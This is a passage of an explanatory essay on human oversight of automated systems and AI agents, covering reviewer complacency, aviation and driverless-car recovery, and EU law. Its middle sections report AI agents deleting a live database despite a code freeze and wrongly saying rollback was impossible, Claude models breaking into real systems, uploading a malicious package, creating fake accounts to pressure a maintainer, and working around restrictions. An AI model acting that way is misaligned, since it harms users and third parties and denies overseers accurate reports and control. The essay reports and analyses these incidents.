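| Reviewers rely on shortcuts | Interviews with 17 developers | Yes |
| Critical thinking declines | Studies of chatbots and other AI tools, including one of brain activity during essay writing | Indirectly |
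| Skills fade | Colonoscopists and older automation | By analogy |
| Overseers lose track of the situation | Endsley and Kiris's students, and other older automation research | Mostly by analogy |
| Careless approval makes agents harder to oversee | Research on chatbots that flatter their users | A prediction |

There is fairly good evidence that people check agents less than they should, but much less evidence that overseeing agents makes people less *able* to check them. A developer who has clicked through 50 requests might still judge the next one well if she had a reason to read it. To show a loss of ability, researchers would have to test how well people find agents' errors, let them supervise agents for several months, and test them again. Mitchell and colleagues report no such test. The colonoscopy studies come closest to that design, and their results are mixed.

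One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. They also think agents' abilities are growing too fast for people to keep up. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and checking whether the reviewer catches them, which could help to settle the question. Airports already test X-ray baggage screeners this way. An employer could treat missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or retraining, and a record kept over months would show whether reviewers were getting worse.

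### An agent deletes a live database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command anyway and deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the events on social media as they happened.

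He questioned the agent and learned that it had deleted the data. He did not know whether he could get it back. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Public accounts don't give an exact recovery time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users could restore a whole project with one click, so the agent's wrong answer may have taken up more time than the repair.

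Lemkin had also misunderstood the code freeze. He had treated it as a mode in which the agent could not change anything, but it was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and said it was working on a mode for planning without changing code. The error was reversible, although Dhanorkar and colleagues mention it as an example of an irreversible one. Lemkin had reason to think it was irreversible only because the agent had told him so.

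Other recoveries have taken longer. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon cloud service had been down for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes and it deleted part of the system to recreate it. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Agents can also cause damage by guessing what the user meant. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job. The agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else.

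### When the people set up the test wrongly

The people running an agent are sometimes wrong about which systems it can reach. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

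This began much like the Sydney flight, with a set-up mistake that the machine then acted on. But the A330's navigation units could not have detected that their starting position was wrong, whereas the models had evidence that their surroundings were real. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic said the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged their behaviour misaligned, meaning it departed from what the developers intended, but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

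Correct information might not have prevented the attacks. In a separate test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

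An AI agent's failure can also go unnoticed for months when nobody is watching for it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and it took two months for anyone to detect and report what had happened, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this and other unintended actions. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

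### Do better tools reduce the need to understand?

If people barely read what they approve, their approval adds little safety. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) concludes that companies should stop requiring human review of routine code and have independent agents review it instead. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. His paper presents no new data, but he notes that human reviewers were never very reliable at finding deep logical errors.

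A person can even make a good system worse. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to companies using "human in the loop" as a reassurance. They cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the person and raise it otherwise. Those studies did not test agents like the ones described here, but the pattern fits Anthropic's experiment, in which the testers caught only six commands that the AI check had missed.

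AI reviewers are improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, had agents review 1,000 changes to public software, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent found 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its top five comments, up from 47.7 per cent for a model released five months earlier. It found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change, so it would have caught many errors that earlier review, if there was any, had missed.

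These figures don't count the agents' false alarms. The agents also did much worse on private company code, where more of the bugs were impossible to spot without knowledge of the wider project. Some relied on a misleading description of the change they were reviewing, much as people rely on an agent's summary. Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to take part in reviews.

Two studies of real projects give mixed evidence. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no class of security weakness that was more common overall in agents' code than in people's, and agents left passwords and similar secrets in their code less often. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects accepted 45 per cent of changes reviewed only by AI, compared with 68 per cent of those reviewed only by people. But changes that no person reviewed were probably less wanted to begin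 with.

Automatic checks on commands have limits too. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, an early version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has since strengthened the check but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

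Undo functions help because most agent actions are reversible. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions and estimated that 0.8 per cent of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

Better tools reduce how much a person needs to understand to approve an agent's routine work, and they change what she needs to know when something goes wrong. Nobody can tell her in detail how the agent decides, but she can do without that if she knows which systems it can reach, what it has done and what she can restore.

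## When should a system not rely on a person to recover it?

A developer can restore deleted code an hour later, but a pilot in a dive has to act at once. Bainbridge thought two things should decide who or what recovers a system: how fast it can fail and how much it costs to stop. Her rule works out roughly like this:

| When the system fails | Response |
|---|---|
| Stopping it is simple and cheap | The machine shuts down automatically |
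| The process can wait several minutes | The operator works out what is wrong, then acts |
| There is less time than that | The operator uses drilled responses to gain time |
| Recovery needs more actions than a person can make in time | The machine makes some, and a highly practised operator makes the rest |
| Harm follows within a few seconds | The machine responds automatically, whatever that costs to build |
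| Harm follows within seconds, no automatic response is reliable, and the cost of failure is unacceptable | Nobody should build the system |

Drilled responses require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Airline pilots had no such practice for the original MCAS, which could reach its nose-down limit in under half a minute.

The rule identifies cases where a person is too slow, but an automatic response can also do harm by acting when nothing is wrong. Suppose a machine fails dangerously *f* times an hour. The operator would recover a share *p* of these failures and an automatic function would recover a share *a*, but the function would also cause *s* equally bad accidents an hour by acting wrongly. Relying on the function instead of the operator is safer if

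*f* × (*a* − *p*) > *s*

If a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, and an operator would recover 60 per cent of failures while an automatic recovery function would recover 95 per cent, the function prevents one more accident than the operator about every 28,600 hours. The function is worth having only if its own mistakes cause accidents less often than that.

### A fighter that pulls itself up

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot has often lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

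The US Air Force first tried warnings, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

In September 2014 the Air Force began fitting aircraft with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which acts by itself. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and continuously calculates the path a recovery would take. If that path is about to touch the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and gives control back to the pilot.

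To decide when the system should act, the engineers had pilots fly many kinds of dive. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the engineers set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. Because the system acts only when the pilot can no longer save himself, it seldom interferes with one who is about to pull up. By comparison, drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to begin responding.

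This caution was deliberate. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, lists the design priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Pilots can override the system, and a conscious pilot can add to its pull-up. The first conscious pilot it saved pulled 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths. The higher count may be out of date, since the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division was still saying "at least" 13 pilots in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения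 с землей* (2026).

These figures come from the system's developers and do not include any harm it has caused, but the saves themselves are convincing. In one, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system had begun to pull the aircraft up by the time he regained consciousness. Israel also plans to fit the system to its F-16s, and the US Navy to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

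Auto GCAS depends on data about the aircraft's position. On the night of 8 December 2020, an F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed in a Michigan forest, killing the pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that he had become disoriented in cloud while trying to realign his navigation system, which had no satellite signal. His aircraft had only a ground warning function, which measured height with a radar altimeter on the underside. The altimeter gives no usable reading in extreme attitudes, so the function would not have warned him. Auto GCAS might not have saved him either, because it relies on the navigation data he was trying to restore.

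### Emergency landings in light aircraft

Many light aircraft carry one pilot and passengers who cannot fly. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to activate Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration first certified in 2020. The system then chooses an airport based on fuel, weather and runway length, flies there, lands and stops the engine. It also announces its plans by radio.

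Its first complete landing in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado and the system switched itself on. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were not incapacitated, but they decided to let the system land the aircraft near Denver. The system's automatic radio messages still reported an incapacitated pilot.

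One emergency is little evidence of how reliable Autoland is. But a passenger with no training has almost no chance of landing the aircraft (*p* is close to zero), so even an imperfect system would save lives if it rarely engaged by mistake. Autoland cannot follow controllers' instructions, so they have to keep other aircraft out of its way.

### Cars that stop by themselves

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so it has to stop safely on its own when something goes wrong. Stopping on a quiet street is the low-risk shutdown in Bainbridge's rule, but stopping in a freeway lane is much riskier because other drivers may hit the car.

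An automatic safety response can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, its normal response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet, whereas a person who had seen her fall would have stayed still.

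Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has by far the longest driverless record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, and the figure doesn't isolate how well the cars recover from their own failures. It is still strong evidence that a system can be safer than ordinary drivers without a person on board to take over.

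An ability to stop safely helps only if the car recognises that it should stop, and Waymo's cars have sometimes failed to recognise this on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets.

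People can still take part in recovery remotely. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can request information from remote staff, such as whether a lane is closed. Waymo says the staff provide information or suggest a path but do not steer the car. They have time to think because the car can usually wait.

Relying on staff to help automated cars works less well when many cars need help at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent staff a confirmation request first. Waymo said the spike in requests caused a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

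Suppose one person supports 40 cars and takes 30 seconds to answer each request for help. If each car sends one request an hour, that person has 20 minutes of work per hour. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, the person has four hours of work per hour. A company that relies on remote staff therefore has to plan for the worst hour or make sure its cars can operate without an answer.

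### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot of a large airliner could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The sleeping pilot would be the backup if the automation failed or the pilot flying fell ill. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, describe several problems with solo stretches of 120 to 150 minutes:

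- **Waking up.** Earlier studies suggest that grogginess can impair a pilot for up to 35 minutes after waking. On Air France 447, only 4 minutes 23 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the end of the recording.
- **Illness.** In a simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. The sensors that the researchers examined were less reliable than a colleague, especially when the pilot was only partly incapacitated.
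- **Checking.** One pilot who was alone during a simulated medical emergency first chose the wrong airport to divert to. The error came to light after the other pilot returned.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and a lone pilot could not leave the controls.

Crews also struggled to work as a team again after a solo stretch was interrupted. But they dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. Grogginess had no measurable effect on performance, though the sleep experiment had few participants and could easily have missed an effect.

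In June 2025, EASA concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for single-pilot operations with current cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend them.

Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would support a lone pilot's handovers, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work, and EASA did not find the arrangement dangerous. But the agency put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a person, and it wants new cockpit technology proven with two pilots first. No one required Boeing to provide comparable proof that pilots could recover from an MCAS failure.

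### Can a person count as a safeguard?

Hollnagel and Dekker cite a study of anaesthetic teams to show how people make up for gaps in a design. The teams' new monitoring equipment did not suit heart operations, so before each operation they reconfigured its display to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen.

People can also adapt in an emergency. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust from both engines at under 3,000 feet. The checklist for losing both engines was written for high altitude, and the crew had time to complete only part of it. They landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision, and all 155 people on board survived. Removing pilots because some failures happen too fast for them to handle would also remove their help in emergencies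 like this one.

Other researchers think that designers and officials use human oversight as an excuse for flawed systems. Wilson and colleagues cite Ben Green, who studies government algorithms and found no good evidence that people can oversee them effectively. Green argues that requiring oversight creates "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability. Bainbridge had earlier described monitoring a computer that makes better decisions than the person watching it as "an impossible task".

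Overestimating what people can do has large effects. Suppose a company assumes that its reviewers will catch 90 per cent of an agent's dangerous commands. If they catch 13.6 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 8.6 times as many dangerous commands will get through as it expects.

An airline can reasonably keep a pilot on board for emergencies that nobody foresaw, even if the manufacturer does not count on her to handle failures that pilots cannot realistically recover from. A fair test would be whether ordinary operators, without forewarning, recover from the complete failure with all its alarms and side effects. Boeing's simulator tests did not meet this standard because they left out the faulty sensor.

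Such tests are expensive, and they cannot cover failures that nobody has imagined. Designers have to judge how much to rely on a person to recover the system from those failures. It is safer to treat human recovery as an extra safeguard than as a reason to leave out an automatic protection.

### What European law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. (Cars and aircraft have their own safety rules.) Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

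- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of this matches what the research suggests operators need. The weakest item is awareness of automation bias, because teaching people about the bias did not reduce omission errors in an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, the Act also generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Two-person crews did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment, although separate checks may work better than shared ones.

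Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer has to catch. A company could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button without testing whether its staff notice when the system is wrong. Regulators could close much of this gap by treating the share of planted errors that staff catch as evidence of whether oversight is effective.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

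Other laws can encourage companies to add a person for appearances. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under EU data protection law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may avoid them by having someone sign off each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

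### Who takes the blame

A person who adds little safety may still be useful to a company after an accident. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest operator takes the blame, even when they had little control, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

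The Michigan F-16 crash partly fits her argument. The investigation board named the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation as the cause. It calculated that he could have pulled out in about 2,000 feet if he had levelled the wings and pulled 7 g immediately at 7,500 feet, but he would have needed to know which way up he was. The board listed his fixation and the degraded satellite navigation as contributing factors, but not the lack of an automatic recovery system.

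A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is harder to classify. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

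Vasquez could have prevented the death, so there was some basis for blaming her. But Uber had given one person a job that people are known to do badly, and she was the only one prosecuted. Operators do not always take the blame. The Paris appeals court held Airbus and Air France entirely responsible for the crash of Flight 447. Elish describes a risk, but a few chosen cases cannot show how common it is.

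There is also a good case for keeping a named person responsible. Someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to look at it carefully, and injured people have someone to hold to account. Otherwise, designers, managers and suppliers can each blame the others.

This kind of responsibility improves safety only if the person has enough information to recognise a failure, enough time to respond and the authority to stop the system. At Uber, the manager who decided that one safety driver was enough had more power to act than the driver did.

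Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how an approved car drives while it is driving itself, and a company is responsible for the car's behaviour. The person becomes responsible again if the car signals them to take over and the warning period runs out, so the law is fair to them only if that period is long enough for them to take over.
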